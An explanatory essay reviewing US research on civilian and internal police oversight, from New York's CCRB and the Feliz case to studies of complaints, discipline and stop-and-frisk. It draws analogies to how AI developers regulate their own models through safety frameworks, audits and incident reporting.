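# What civilian police oversight research teaches about self-regulation by AI developers

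## What is police oversight, and why compare it with self-regulation by AI developers?

Police oversight means checking how officers use their powers and holding them to account when they misuse them. In the United States, much of it happens inside the police department. An internal affairs unit, staffed mainly by officers, investigates complaints against colleagues in their department, and the chief usually decides on any punishment. Many cities have also added a civilian oversight body, which is an agency or board outside the police chain of command that reviews, investigates or audits police conduct.

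AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also do much of their own checking. Under this self-regulation, they write their safety rules, test their models against those rules and decide what to do about a bad result. Outsiders have the same doubts about this that they have about police internal affairs units. The argument about police is much older, and researchers have collected evidence on it for decades.

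### Internal affairs and the three civilian models

Supporters of civilian oversight usually argue that civilians will investigate complaints more fairly, uphold more of them and so deter more misconduct. Miller (2002), in *Civilian Oversight of Policing*, a literature review for the Vera Institute of Justice, warned that these claims were largely untested and hard to test. The obvious measure is the share of complaints sustained, meaning that investigators found that the alleged conduct happened and broke the rules. But a new civilian body may change which complaints people bring, making the shares before and after its creation hard to compare. Miller also gave two arguments for civilian oversight that do not depend on better results: people need to see that complaints get a fair hearing, and citizens in a democracy should have some say over officials who can detain them or use force on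 them.

Police unions have generally argued that civilians lack the technical background to judge police work or will be biased against officers. Some critics add that a chief who loses control of investigations also loses responsibility for discipline.

*Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement* (De Angelis, Rosenthal and Buchner, 2016) gives the fullest description of the American bodies. The team found 144 nationwide and collected data from the heads of 97. It grouped those 97 by the work each did most often, then checked the grouping against mission statements and legal powers.

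Review-focused bodies were the largest group, at 39 of the 97, or about 40 percent. Internal affairs investigates, and the civilians read the finished file. They can tell the chief they disagree with a finding or ask for more work on the case. Most members are volunteers, and few of these bodies can compel anyone to testify or hand over records. Review bodies cost little, which suits small towns, but De Angelis and colleagues note that some rely on the police even for a meeting room.

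Investigation-focused bodies (34, about 35 percent) employ their own investigators, who interview witnesses and officers and gather evidence. Some handle complaints from the public in place of internal affairs, and others work alongside it. This model is the most independent and the most expensive to run, although the cost per case need not be higher. In Minneapolis in the 1990s, a civilian investigation cost $3,649, compared with $6,278 for an internal affairs investigation.

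The remaining 24, about 25 percent, were auditors or monitors. They look for patterns across many complaints, stops or uses of force, and recommend changes to policy and training. Miller gives an example from Los Angeles County, where Merrick Bobb, the sheriff's department's civilian monitor, examined a run of shootings by officers at one station and found that trainees had been involved in a third of them. Bobb recommended spreading new officers more evenly across the department. An investigation of any single shooting probably wouldn't have led to that advice.

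A court-appointed monitor has a different role, despite the name. It checks whether a police department is complying with a consent decree, a reform agreement that a court can enforce, and reports to the judge. A consent decree can follow a pattern-or-practice investigation, a federal or state inquiry into whether a whole department routinely breaks the law.

The percentages describe the 97 bodies and should not be generalized much further. *Models of Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement*, published by NACOLE, the national association of oversight practitioners, reports that review-focused bodies make up nearly 62 percent of the total. *Survey Says*, a law review article on the hundred largest US cities, found some form of civilian oversight in 61 of them. It counted functions rather than bodies, and found review in 38 cities, independent investigation in 21 and auditing in 7. The categories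 also overlap, since 61 percent of auditors and monitors in the 2016 data had the authority to run their own investigations.

Very few oversight bodies of any type can discipline an officer. Walker and Bumphus (1991) surveyed police departments in the fifty largest cities and found that 60 percent had some civilian review procedure, but none of those procedures included the power to impose discipline. Ofer (2016) examined the fifty largest departments in *Getting It Right*, counting only boards that investigate complaints themselves. He found 24, of which six had some disciplinary authority. One of the six, in Newark, had been created by ordinance but was not yet operating. Ofer ran the American Civil Liberties Union in New Jersey and had campaigned for the Newark board, so he was not neutral, but he lists each board, which makes his count easy to check.

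Having "some" authority can mean sharing it with the police. In San Francisco, the police chief handles suspensions of up to ten days and a civilian commission decides on heavier penalties, according to *Civilian Oversight as a Police Accountability Mechanism* (Raffish, 2021).

### How New York's board left the police department

New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) investigates complaints against police officers but cannot punish them. It began as part of the police department. The CCRB's *History* traces it to 1950, when a coalition of 18 organisations began pressing the city over police misconduct towards Puerto Rican and Black residents. The department responded in 1953 by setting up a board of three deputy police commissioners. Police officers investigated the complaints, and the deputy commissioners decided whether to recommend discipline.

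In the 1960s Mayor John Lindsay put four civilians on the board. The main police union forced a ballot on the change in 1966 and won overwhelmingly, and the board became all police again. In 1987 a mixed board replaced it, with six members chosen by the mayor and six by the police commissioner. Civilian investigators began working alongside police investigators, under police supervisors.

In August 1988, video of a riot in Tompkins Square Park showed officers hitting people with nightsticks and covering the identifying marks on their shields. The board's own report was scathing. It also said the board could not get film from local news organisations because it lacked subpoena power, the legal power to demand evidence. In 1993 Mayor David Dinkins and the City Council made the board all-civilian and independent of the department, and gave it subpoena power and the authority to recommend discipline.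 Off-duty officers had rioted at City Hall the year before to try to stop these changes.

The separation was never complete. The police commissioner still designates three of the fifteen members.

### One complaint, from intake to decision

In 2019 a police lieutenant shot and killed Allan Feliz during a traffic stop in the Bronx. The state attorney general declined to bring criminal charges, and the family turned to the board. *The NYPD Has Final Say on Civilian Oversight* (French, 2026) follows the case from there. It went through every stage of the oversight process, though a killing is an extreme case. Officers who face the board usually stand to lose a few vacation days or be sent for training.

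**Intake.** Anyone who suffers or witnesses misconduct can complain online, by phone, by post or in person. Staff check that the complaint falls into one of five categories: force, abuse of authority (which includes bad searches and arrests), discourtesy, offensive language, and lying to the board's investigators. They send everything else to other agencies. An investigator then interviews the complainant. Many cases end at around this stage because witnesses disappear or complainants give up. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board’s Investigations* covers 8,801 complaints that the board closed between January 2024 and June 2025. The board fully investigated 3,445 of them and closed another 3,234 because a full investigation was impossible. The rest went to mediation or closed in other ways.

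**Evidence.** Investigators visit the scene, look for cameras and witnesses, and can subpoena records from shops and hospitals. The CCRB's *Complaint Process* also lists what they need from the police: duty rosters, command logs, stop-and-frisk forms, and body-camera footage. Officers must come in for an interview and answer truthfully. But the department controls when the footage arrives. By French's account, it held on to the Feliz case for two years. By then, the deadline for most disciplinary charges, 18 months after the incident, had passed, so the board's lawyers had to prove that the lieutenant had broken state law. Before the deadline, a breach of department policy would have been enough.

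**Finding.** The investigator writes a closing report that recommends a finding on each allegation. The evidence must make the finding more likely than not. In the CCRB's *Investigation Results*, "substantiated" (New York's word for "sustained") means the officer committed the alleged act and had no legal justification. "Within NYPD guidelines" means the officer committed the act but it was lawful. "Unfounded" means the act did not happen, and "unable to determine" means there was too little evidence to decide. In the Feliz case, the investigators substantiated five charges against four officers.

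**Board vote.** Three board members then vote, and two votes decide the outcome. Normally one member comes from the mayor's appointees, one from the council's and one from the police commissioner's. The Feliz panel kept two of the five charges, both against the lieutenant who fired. French reports that panels have historically disagreed with their investigators in about one case in ten.

**Recommendation.** The panel chooses a penalty using guidelines that the police department issued in 2021 and that the board agreed to follow except in extraordinary circumstances. Cases with lesser penalties, from training up to the loss of ten days, go to department lawyers, who review the file and normally pass it up the chain of command. For the most serious misconduct, the board's lawyers usually prosecute the officer at a disciplinary trial at police headquarters, where the judge is a department official.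 In 2025 that judge found the lieutenant guilty and recommended firing him.

The police commissioner can accept, reject or change any recommendation, plea deal or verdict, but must explain in writing any departure from the board's recommendation. Commissioner Jessica Tisch overturned the verdict against the lieutenant, who kept his job, on the ground that the attorney general had not prosecuted. A civil rights group is suing her, arguing that she applied the wrong standard of proof. Tisch has followed the board more often than some of her predecessors. The concurrence rate, which is the share of the board's recommendations that the commissioner imposes in full or exceeds, has varied widely between commissioners.

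### The counterparts at AI developers

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold, such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The police counterpart is a department's own rulebook, which internal affairs applies. New York's penalty guidelines are a close match because the department wrote them, they are advisory, and the head of the department makes the final decision on when to depart from them.

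A third-party audit is an examination of a developer's models, safeguards or compliance by an outside organisation. It corresponds to civilian oversight of police, and the three police models help distinguish kinds of audit that a company could all describe in a press release as "independently audited". An auditor who reads the company's test report and comments on it is doing review. One who runs new tests on the model is investigating. One who examines a year of safety decisions for patterns is closest to Bobb in Los Angeles.

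Incident reporting means telling a regulator or another outside body that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. The nearest police equivalent is a complaint and the investigation that follows. This match is looser than the other two because the developer may be the only party that knows an AI incident took place, whereas the Feliz family knew that Allan Feliz was dead and roughly how he died.

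All three pairs share the same problem. An organisation has specialised knowledge, its mistakes fall on the public, and it holds most of the evidence about its own conduct. In a police department, that evidence is the footage, the logs and the memories of the officer's colleagues. At an AI developer, it is the model itself, the test results, the records of how people used the system, and the staff who know which warnings came up before release. An outsider has to ask for nearly all of this evidence and then understand it. The unions complain that civilians cannot judge police work. An engineer could easily make the same complaint about AI development, where it may well have more force.

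This research covers police departments, officers and oversight boards, so applying its findings to AI developers is an inference that police data cannot confirm. Companies differ from police departments in ways that could make the comparison invalid, such as facing competition. The police evidence is also limited. *Civilian Oversight*, a policy assessment by the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, concluded that there is no rigorous empirical research on the impact of civilian oversight and that the weaker studies have mixed results. Developers and regulators can still use New York's experience to see where an oversight process tends to stall, but it is much harder to learn from this literature how much misconduct a given kind of oversight prevents, even for police.

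## Do police behave differently where a civilian oversight body exists?

Researchers have not shown that police behave differently where a civilian oversight body exists. Several teams have compared American cities with and without one, and their results conflict. A study of 242 cities over four decades found no lasting change in police behaviour after a city created a board. A few other studies report better outcomes where the body has broader authority, but cities choose how much authority to grant, so other differences between the cities could explain those outcomes.

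### What complaint figures measure

Complaints are the most obvious data to use, but complaint rates can differ for reasons other than police behavior. *Citizen Complaints about Police Use of Force* (Hickman 2006), a national survey by the US Justice Department's statistics bureau, found that large state and local agencies received more than 26,000 complaints about force in 2002. City departments had 9.5 complaints per 100 officers, compared with 6.6 across all large agencies. City officers may misuse force more often, or city residents may find it easier to complain. The bureau warned that the number of complaints and their outcomes can vary with how each agency handles them.

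Most people who think the police mistreated them never file a complaint. *The Democratic Deficit in American Policing* (Krishnamurthy, 2023) cites a 2015 national survey in which only about 4 percent of respondents who reported misconduct had made a formal complaint. If that share rose to 8 percent, complaints would double even if officers' behavior didn't change.

A civilian oversight body could plausibly cause a rise in complaints. Krishnamurthy showed each of 1,537 Chicago residents one of four proposed boards, which varied in whether voters elected the members and whether the board could discipline officers. When the board was elected and had disciplinary power, people were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would report misconduct or attend its meetings. These were stated intentions, and filing a real complaint takes more effort. Still, a board that wins public confidence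 could make its police department look worse in complaint statistics. A new channel for reporting AI incidents could likewise make a developer's incident record look worse.

The share of complaints sustained is flawed in a different way, because it depends on who judges them. Earlier studies of complaints about force found shares ranging from zero in one Midwestern department to nearly 12 percent across Washington State. Investigators' habits also affect the figures. Ba and colleagues analysed more than 25,000 allegations in three of the five largest US departments. They found that investigators used vague labels that played down serious allegations in public data, and closed cases when complainants did not complete long, elaborate procedures.

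The two main studies of sustained complaints point in opposite directions. Terrill and Ingram (2015), in *Citizen Complaints Against the Police*, examined two years of complaints in eight cities. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, they found that the odds of investigators sustaining a complaint were 78 percent higher where independent civilian review was part of the process. Odds differ from probability, so if investigators sustain 10 percent of complaints without civilian review, 78 percent higher odds would bring that to between 16 and 17 percent.

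This result came from cities using the review-focused model, in which internal affairs does the investigating. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that stronger oversight bodies do better.

Hickman's national figures showed the opposite pattern. Departments with a civilian review board sustained 6 percent of complaints about force, compared with 11 percent in departments without one. About 19 percent of large city departments had a board, and only a quarter of those boards could investigate independently with subpoena power, according to *US Department of Justice Issues Report on Use of Force Complaints* (2006), a summary by the Office of Police Complaints, Washington DC's civilian oversight body.

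Both results could be correct. Suppose a city sustains 10 of 100 complaints. After it creates a board, people bring 200 complaints and investigators sustain 14. More officers face a finding against them, but the sustained rate has fallen from 10 percent to 7. Terrill and Ingram themselves call the rate an imprecise measure of effectiveness. Neither study can show whether officers treated people better.

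### Arrests, killings and violent crime

Other researchers have studied police actions instead of complaints. In *Social Accountability and Institutional Change*, Ali and Pirog (2019) used a survey of civilian bodies in 80 jurisdictions to study racial disparities in arrests for disorderly conduct and in killings by police. They found that disparities fell more where the body had wider authority and where officers had more discretion.

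The two outcomes differ in how much choice an officer has. Disorderly conduct is a minor and loosely defined offence, so an officer can often let it go. An encounter that ends in a killing usually involves some real or perceived danger, which leaves less room for oversight to change the officer's decision.

*Studying Citizen Oversight of Police*, the UMBC School of Public Policy's summary of research by Mir Usman Ali, who teaches there, reports that cities with investigative bodies had smaller disparities in both arrests and killings. In cities with monitors, only the disparity in arrests was smaller. According to the summary, disparities fell only where the local government kept supplying staff and money.

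A later study, Ali and Wright's *Use of Performance Information and External Accountability* (2024), found that body-worn cameras on their own made no difference to racial disparities, but the disparity in disorderly conduct arrests was lower in cities that had both cameras and a civilian oversight body. Ali and Wright argue that supervisors who review footage alone tend to find reasons to excuse the officer, such as that nobody can judge the incident without having been there, and that an outside reviewer makes this harder. Killings by police also fell in cities that had both, but they fell for Black and white people alike, so the disparity did not change. This is somewhat at odds with the earlier finding on killings, although the two studies made different comparisons.

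The boldest claims are about crime. *Examining the Accountability-Performance Link* (Ali and Nicholson-Crotty, 2020) analyzed data from 1981 to 2015 on 217 cities of more than 100,000 people. It found less violent crime and fewer killings of on-duty police officers in cities whose civilian oversight bodies had broad authority, but more violent crime where those bodies had narrow authority.

Weak boards probably look worse than no board in this study because cities with rising crime and a troubled police department were inclined to set them up. It is hard to see how a few volunteers reading finished case files would make a city more violent. The Council on Criminal Justice makes a related criticism of both this study and Ali and Pirog's, that neither design accounted for other changes during the period, such as separate police reforms.

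Headley (2021), in *Accountability and Police Use of Force*, found that departments with more minority officers used less force, and that this relationship was stronger where a civilian review board existed. Headley compared departments at a single point in time, so the study cannot show whether the boards changed anything. A city that recruits a diverse police force and creates a board may have had a different attitude to policing from the start.

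### Comparing like with like

Kim (2022), in *The Effect of Civilian Oversight on Police Organizational Performance*, used propensity score matching to try to make the comparison fairer. Kim used each agency's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have civilian oversight, then compared agencies that had oversight with agencies that had a similar likelihood but no oversight.

Kim looked at arrests, crime, deadly force, killings of officers and clearance rates (the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually by arresting someone). The only significant difference was in clearance rates, which were 2.71 percentage points lower where civilian oversight existed. Kim found no support for the gains in public and officer safety that Ali and Nicholson-Crotty reported for bodies with broad authority.

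The lower clearance rate could mean that officers do less discretionary work because they are under scrutiny. It could also come from a flaw in the matching, which can balance only the characteristics that researchers have measured. A recent scandal or a collapse in trust between residents and police is hard to measure.

Krishnamurthy's study of board adoption has a stronger design because it follows the same cities over time. It covers 242 cities with more than 100,000 residents from 1980 to 2020, though the data on killings begin in 2000. For each city that created a board, he selected up to 20 comparison cities that had the same board status as that city in each of the previous five years. He gave more weight to those with a similar population, demographics, police budget and number of officers. He then measured how much policing changed in the city with the new board and subtracted the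 change in the comparison cities over the same years. This removes the effect of any differences between the cities that stay constant over time.

He found no detectable effect on killings by police in the five years after a board began. In four of those years, the estimated effect was a slight increase. Low-level arrests fell by about 9 percent, or roughly 160 a year in each city, but this drop could have been due to chance. Low-level arrests of Black residents fell by a statistically significant amount in the first year, nearly 120 per 100,000 residents, and then returned to their old level.

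Krishnamurthy also checked how many homicides police solved. If officers did less work, arrests and shootings might both fall, and a reader could mistake that for better policing. A drop in solved homicides would reveal this, but he found no significant change there either.

These results do not prove that boards have no effect. The cities averaged only 1.39 killings by police per year, so a board that cut killings by a fifth would save about one life per city every three or four years, which a study could easily miss. Krishnamurthy also had no measure of rudeness or unlawful searches, which a board may influence more easily than shootings.

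A bigger limitation is that almost 90 percent of the boards could not discipline officers, so the study mostly tests weak boards. Krishnamurthy had too few strong ones to analyse separately. Even a board with formal powers may not use them. A former supervisor at Chicago's oversight board told him that the board had the authority to fire or suspend officers and had never used it.

The most relevant recent meta-analysis does not cover civilian boards, so its averages are not evidence for or against civilian oversight. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues at the American Institutes for Research, 2025) searched for rigorous American studies of any reform aimed at police use of force, and combined 18 of them. Ten were about body-worn cameras and five about training. The other three examined Tasers, education requirements for recruits, and federal oversight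 together with court rulings. On average, the reforms were associated with 11 percent less force and 18 percent fewer complaints, but neither figure was statistically significant.

In his review *Evaluating the Performance of External Oversight Bodies*, Brereton (2000) concluded that independent oversight had generally affected investigations and police conduct less than reformers would have predicted. He thought poor data and methods might explain part of this, but doubted that better research would change this conclusion much. He also noted that most oversight bodies did not routinely monitor their own performance.

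### Whether boards make people trust the police

Ali's explanation for the lower crime rates is that people who trust someone to investigate police misconduct fairly will be less aggressive towards officers and more willing to give them information. *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) tested the first step of this argument, that a board raises trust at all.

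The researchers gave 2,503 American adults a short story about a police officer who swore at someone, used a Taser on them or fired a gun at them while trying to serve an arrest warrant. In some versions, the police chief alone announced whether the officer had acted appropriately. In others, a civilian board also investigated and either agreed or disagreed with the chief. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences in the answers should come from the story rather than from who read it.

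Adding a board barely changed how fair people thought the investigation was. The average rating rose by 0.03 points on a five-point scale, well within the range of chance. But people who strongly disliked the police found the process fairer with a board.

Disagreement between the board and the chief had a much larger effect. Trust in the chief's future decisions fell by 0.35 points when the board found misconduct after the chief had cleared the officer, and by 0.41 points when the chief found misconduct and the board cleared the officer. Agreement did not significantly increase trust in the chief. Trust in the board was also lower when the two disagreed than when they agreed.

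Political loyalty explains some of this. When the institutions disagreed, about 70 percent of Democrats sided with the one that had found misconduct, and more than 60 percent of Republicans sided with the one that had not. Many people seem to have cared more about the verdict than about which institution reached it.

Schiff and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why police chiefs resist civilian oversight, since a board that agrees with them brings little benefit and one that disagrees lowers public trust in them. But people should trust a chief less if the chief has wrongly cleared an officer, and a board that never disagreed would be useless as a check. The experiment also measured reactions to a single fictional case, not how people feel after living with a real board for years. Only 12 percent of the participants knew of a board in their own community.

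### Why cities with boards are different

Fewer than 200 of roughly 18,000 American police agencies have an active civilian review board, and most of those are in the largest cities, according to *Police Reform from the Top Down* (Adams, McCrain and colleagues, 2024). Of the 97 civilian bodies that De Angelis and colleagues surveyed, nearly eight in ten began after a local crisis over excessive force or racially biased policing. The most serious problem with this literature is that cities tend to create boards after something has gone wrong, so a difference between cities with and without boards may have nothing to do with the boards.

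The bias can make a board look harmful. St. Louis created one in the months after an officer in nearby Ferguson killed Michael Brown in 2014. According to Krishnamurthy, St. Louis police shot 53 people from 2015 on, killing 27, and the board had reviewed none of those cases. Anyone comparing St. Louis with a calmer city where people saw no need for a board would find more police violence in the city with oversight, even though the board didn't cause it.

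Creating a board after a crisis can also make the board look effective. A crisis often comes in an unusually bad year, and the following year is likely to be better whatever the city does. The same crisis may bring a new police chief, new training or a federal investigation that ends in a consent decree. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of the improvement to the board.

Krishnamurthy's method partly addresses this problem. After matching and weighting, arrests and killings had followed similar trends in both groups of cities before the boards began. But he matched cities on size, demographics, police resources and board history, not on whether they had just been through a scandal.

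Selection is an even harder problem when comparing strong boards with weak ones. Police unions in Newark and Albuquerque went to court to block boards with stronger powers, and Utah's legislature banned strong boards across the state. A city that gets a powerful board despite such opposition probably has politicians and voters who press the police in other ways too. Ali found that disparities fell only where local government kept up its support, which fits this explanation as well as his own. Comparisons of AI developers would have a similar problem if those that volunteered for the toughest third-party audits were already the most careful.

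Officials are nonetheless starting to base policy on the idea that stronger oversight works better. The RIPA Board, which advises California on racial and identity profiling by police, has circulated an outline whose thesis is that "more robust" civilian oversight increases public safety and reduces profiling (RIPA Board's *2026 Accountability Draft Report Section Outline*). In its October 2025 draft, the Board claims only a correlation, which is what the evidence supports.

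The hypothesis that oversight boards with more authority get better results is reasonable but thinly supported. The Council on Criminal Justice leaned towards it in 2021 while warning that the studies had design flaws. Ali is an author of both main studies supporting it, and no independent team has reproduced their results with a stronger design. The studies that found no effect are little evidence against it, because most of the boards they could observe had little authority. A city that has already decided to create a board could reasonably use this evidence to help justify giving it real powers, but not to predict how much misconduct those powers would prevent. Krishnamurthy suggests that researchers should next study changes within individual cities, such as a board gaining or losing a power, which would at least hold the city's history constant.

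## When do investigations and discipline change an officer's conduct?

Investigations and discipline seem to change officers' conduct when a finding can damage their careers, or when supervisors routinely read their written reasons for decisions. An investigation that ends in a talk with a supervisor probably changes little. The best evidence comes from three cities, and the two main studies of investigations appear to contradict each other.

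### The case for internal oversight

Police unions object that civilians lack technical background. That objection is also an argument for internal affairs, whose investigators know what a lawful search looks like and can recognize implausible parts of a colleague's report. Supervisors work with their officers every working day and can correct a bad habit before anyone gets hurt, while a civilian board usually hears about it only after a complaint.

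Police managers can also affect an officer's career. Schanzenbach (2022), in *Policing the Police*, found that American police earn more than comparable workers and have unusually secure jobs, early retirement and generous pensions. In theory, this encourages good behaviour because officers have a lot to lose. But it only works if misconduct puts their job, promotion or pension at risk.

Schanzenbach argues that investigations and discipline rarely change an officer's conduct, because union contracts and civil service laws limit what managers can do. In Chicago, about 80 percent of assignments to units and shifts depend on seniority alone. Managers can consider an officer's disciplinary history when choosing whom to promote, but the union contract bars them from using complaints that investigators did not sustain. Consent decrees usually leave such contracts in force.

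His Chicago data suggest that closer control might reduce complaints. Complaints generally become rarer as officers gain experience. Officers with three to five years in the job draw more than twice as many as those with ten to twelve, after adjusting for district and year. But the newest officers also have low complaint rates. They spend their first 13 months on probation, when supervisors watch them closely and can easily dismiss them. However, their assignments are also more limited, so they may have fewer chances to upset anyone.

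### Emergency calls in an unnamed city

Comparing officers before and after an investigation may not show whether internal affairs changed their conduct. An officer who has just received a complaint may move to a desk job or choose quieter work. Arrests and uses of force would then fall, and a researcher could mistake the change of duties for a change of conduct.

Mikdash (2023), in *The Impact of Internal Oversight on Arrest and Use of Force*, studied a city where this is much less of a problem. The city, which she agreed not to name, is one of the 30 largest in the United States. When someone calls 911 there, the dispatcher must send the nearest officer working that patrol area and shift, so officers under investigation cannot pick the easy calls. Mikdash checked this in practice and found that after a complaint, dispatchers were about as likely as before to send the officer out on a given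 day, and to much the same kinds of calls.

She linked 911 calls from 2014 to 2016 to internal affairs records on 776 officers. She used regression discontinuity to look for a sudden change in an officer's behaviour around the day a complaint arrived. She also compared investigated officers with officers who had never faced an investigation, using a method similar to Krishnamurthy's comparison of cities.

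Neither method showed an effect. Before a complaint, about 57 in every 1,000 calls ended in an arrest and about 2 in 1,000 ended in force. The rates were nearly the same afterwards. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a fall in arrests of more than 4 percent and a fall in force of more than 25 percent. Arrests that prosecutors declined to pursue, which Mikdash used as a proxy for bad arrests, did not change significantly either. She also found no clear effect when investigators sustained the complaint, or even when the department suspended the officer.

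Mikdash's conclusion that the current system of internal oversight has no impact on police behaviour is too strong, partly because very few of the complaints that investigators sustained were about excessive force. Her sample takes the first complaint against each officer in the period, and investigators sustained 52 percent of them, far above the usual rate for complaints from the public. She classes about 86 percent of the sustained complaints as internal matters, such as gossiping or failing to file a report, and only 1 percent concerned excessive force. Her figures imply that about 154 of the 776 complaints alleged excessive force and that investigators sustained around five of those.

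The most common penalty was counselling, which followed 64 percent of sustained complaints. Counselling an officer about a missing report is unlikely to change how often that officer uses force.

The results for serious penalties are also much less precise than the headline result. The department suspended only about 43 of these officers, and force is so rare that it could have fallen by more than half after a suspension without the study detecting it. Mikdash's percentages obscure this because, for sustained complaints and for each type of penalty, she divides the change in force by the arrest rate, which is about 25 times the rate of force. This makes the changes look tiny.

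The study also cannot show what would happen without internal affairs. Nearly nine in ten of the officers had more than one complaint between 2014 and 2021, so most were familiar with the process. The threat of an investigation may restrain every officer all the time, in which case one more investigation would add little. Testing that would require comparing them with officers who face no internal affairs unit, but nearly every large American department has one.

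### Sustained complaints in Chicago

*Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It found strong evidence in Chicago data that officers commit less misconduct after investigators sustain a complaint against them. Mikdash, citing a 2020 draft of the paper, reports that later civilian complaints fell by 40 percent.

The draft counted only later complaints that investigators did not sustain. These were nearly all complaints in Chicago, where investigators sustained only 2.6 percent of 29,000 complaints, according to a HuffPost analysis republished by the Invisible Institute, a Chicago journalism organisation. Unsustained complaints are also informative, since *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2019) found that officers with many complaints were more likely to face civil rights lawsuits later.

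Here too, the officers may have met fewer people, either because they were on desk duty or because they had disengaged, staying on patrol but avoiding work. If desk duty were responsible, the fall in complaints should come from officers who left the street. If disengagement were responsible, the officers' work should drop along with the complaints against them. Rozema and Schanzenbach found no evidence that either explained the result. They concluded that conduct had improved, partly because of the oversight itself and partly because officers worried about promotion, salary and desirable assignments.

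Chicago's promotion rules make this plausible, because only sustained complaints can formally count against an officer. An officer who has seen colleagues face dozens of complaints without consequence may be shocked when one is sustained.

### Why the two studies disagree

The findings conflict much less when we compare the same kind of complaint. The Chicago result concerns sustained complaints from civilians, and Mikdash had only about 56 of those. Arrests fell by an estimated 17 percent after them, although the evidence for this was weak. Her estimate for force is so imprecise that it is consistent with a fall of 40 percent or more. Her study therefore gives little reason to doubt the Chicago finding. It shows that the average complaint, in a city where most were internal and penalties were mild, had little effect on arrests and no large effect on force.

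The studies also measured different behaviour. Civilian complaints in Chicago cover verbal abuse, unlawful searches and wrongful arrests as well as excessive force. Both studies would be right if officers became more polite after a sustained complaint, and so drew fewer new complaints, but used force just as often.

Emergency calls also leave out much of the work in which officers have the most choice. On a 911 call, someone has asked for the police and a dispatcher has picked the officer, but officers decide for themselves whether to stop someone on the street. After an investigation or discipline, an officer might make fewer dubious stops, which would reduce complaints in Chicago. That improvement would not show up in Mikdash's data because her comparison is limited to emergency calls, where the dispatch rule makes it fair.

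Penalties are harder to compare. Mikdash suggests that weak penalties may explain her result, along with investigators' loyalty to fellow officers and the influence of unions. A finding's effect on an officer's career may matter more than the formal punishment. In her city, 74 percent of officers faced at least one investigation between 2014 and 2021, and about half of the complaints she studied succeeded, so a finding can hardly have set an officer apart there, though it did in Chicago.

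The investigators were different too. Mikdash studied investigations by internal affairs, where the police chief approved any penalty. In Chicago, as of 2014, internal affairs shared investigations with a civilian agency, the Independent Police Review Authority. A guide from the City of Chicago (2025) describes a similar split today. The Civilian Office of Police Accountability receives complaints, and either it or the police department investigates, depending on the allegation.

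The Chicago result therefore doesn't clearly show that police can discipline themselves, because civilians probably produced some of the findings that changed officers' behaviour. Other Chicago research also suggests that outside pressure affects conduct. Jordan and Kim (2025), in *Strengthening police oversight*, found that officers drew fewer new complaints in the first months of a case when the supervising investigator tended to open more investigations. Schanzenbach cites a study in which serious complaints fell after the police union warned members that complaint records would become public.

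The kind of complaint and the choice of outcome probably explain most of the disagreement, but nobody has tested this directly. Rozema and Schanzenbach published their data and code, so another team could try to separate internal affairs findings from civilian findings.

### A written reason for every stop

Discipline comes after the event, but supervisors can also change what officers must do at the time. Many researchers doubted that this would work, because officers spend most of their time out of their supervisors' sight. In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (2018), Mummolo cites work by political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates, who found no evidence that policies or sanctions curbed police violence. They thought officers mostly follow rules they already agree with. Mummolo tested whether an order about street stops in New York changed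 officers' conduct.

During much of the 2000s, many New York officers said they risked punishment if they did not report enough stops. The number of stops reached nearly 700,000 in 2011. From 2008 to 2012, almost 90 percent of stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons. Officers recorded each stop on a form with tick boxes and short fields. They were also supposed to note the details in a logbook, but did not have to hand those notes in.

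On 4 March 2013, lawyers in a class action against the city asked a federal court to make officers justify every stop in writing. They had been asking for this for ten years. The next day, the department's chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy their notes on the reason for each stop and give the copies to a supervisor after every shift.

Mummolo analysed about 830,000 stops from 2008 to 2015 in which the officer suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5 percent of these stops. On the day of the order, the rate jumped by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Officers made fewer weapon stops, by as many as 120 a day in some estimates, but the number in which they found a weapon did not immediately change. They had apparently given up the stops least likely to turn up a weapon.

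Making fewer stops would not have been enough to raise the share that produced a weapon. Stops had already dropped sharply in 2012, and that share had barely moved. Mummolo interviewed six officers about what was different this time. One recalled that supervisors used to read the notes only when someone made an allegation or a case went to court. After the order, some officers thought their bosses were looking for reasons to punish them. They still had good reason to make a promising stop, because finding an illegal gun brought prestige.

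Officers probably did not fake the improvement by recording failed weapon stops under another crime, because stops for other crimes also fell and did not start to look more like weapon stops. Other evidence also suggests that officers did not leave failed stops off the record. Mummolo found the same improvement among officers in uniform, who would have more trouble hiding a stop because the person they stopped could identify them. He found no rise in homicides after the order.

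He attributes only the immediate change to the order, because a court ruling against the city and a new police commissioner soon followed. There was no evidence that the order closed the racial gap in how often stops produced a weapon. Recorded stops kept falling, to fewer than 10,000 by 2020. But *Simulating Reform* (2026), an article on the persistence of stop-and-frisk in New York, casts doubt on whether the official figures show that the practice has ended.

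### Where internal oversight has worked

The New York order affected a decision over which officers had discretion. They could skip a doubtful stop with little consequence, and they had to write a note for a supervisor about each stop they made. Officers often use force during emergency calls in response to someone else's behaviour, so a rule is less able to change it. Mummolo expects work that generates no reports to be much harder to improve.

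Officers also have to believe that someone will use the record against them. In New York, the expectation of closer scrutiny seems to have been enough to change conduct. In Chicago, a sustained complaint could count against an officer who wanted promotion. If a department sustains half its complaints but mostly responds with counseling, most of its findings give officers little to fear.

Managers must also want the change. New York's officers made hundreds of thousands of fruitless stops under commanders who rewarded high numbers. Schanzenbach wants supervisors to have more power over assignments and promotion, but accepts that this will help only if they have reasons to use it well. Some supervisors would rather avoid the trouble. The Illinois Attorney General's *JPD’s Flawed Accountability Systems Contribute to Patterns of Unlawful Policing* says that internal affairs in Joliet, Illinois,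 could close a case without a full investigation or leave it to the accused officer's immediate supervisor. That supervisor may know the officer best, but also has to keep working with them.

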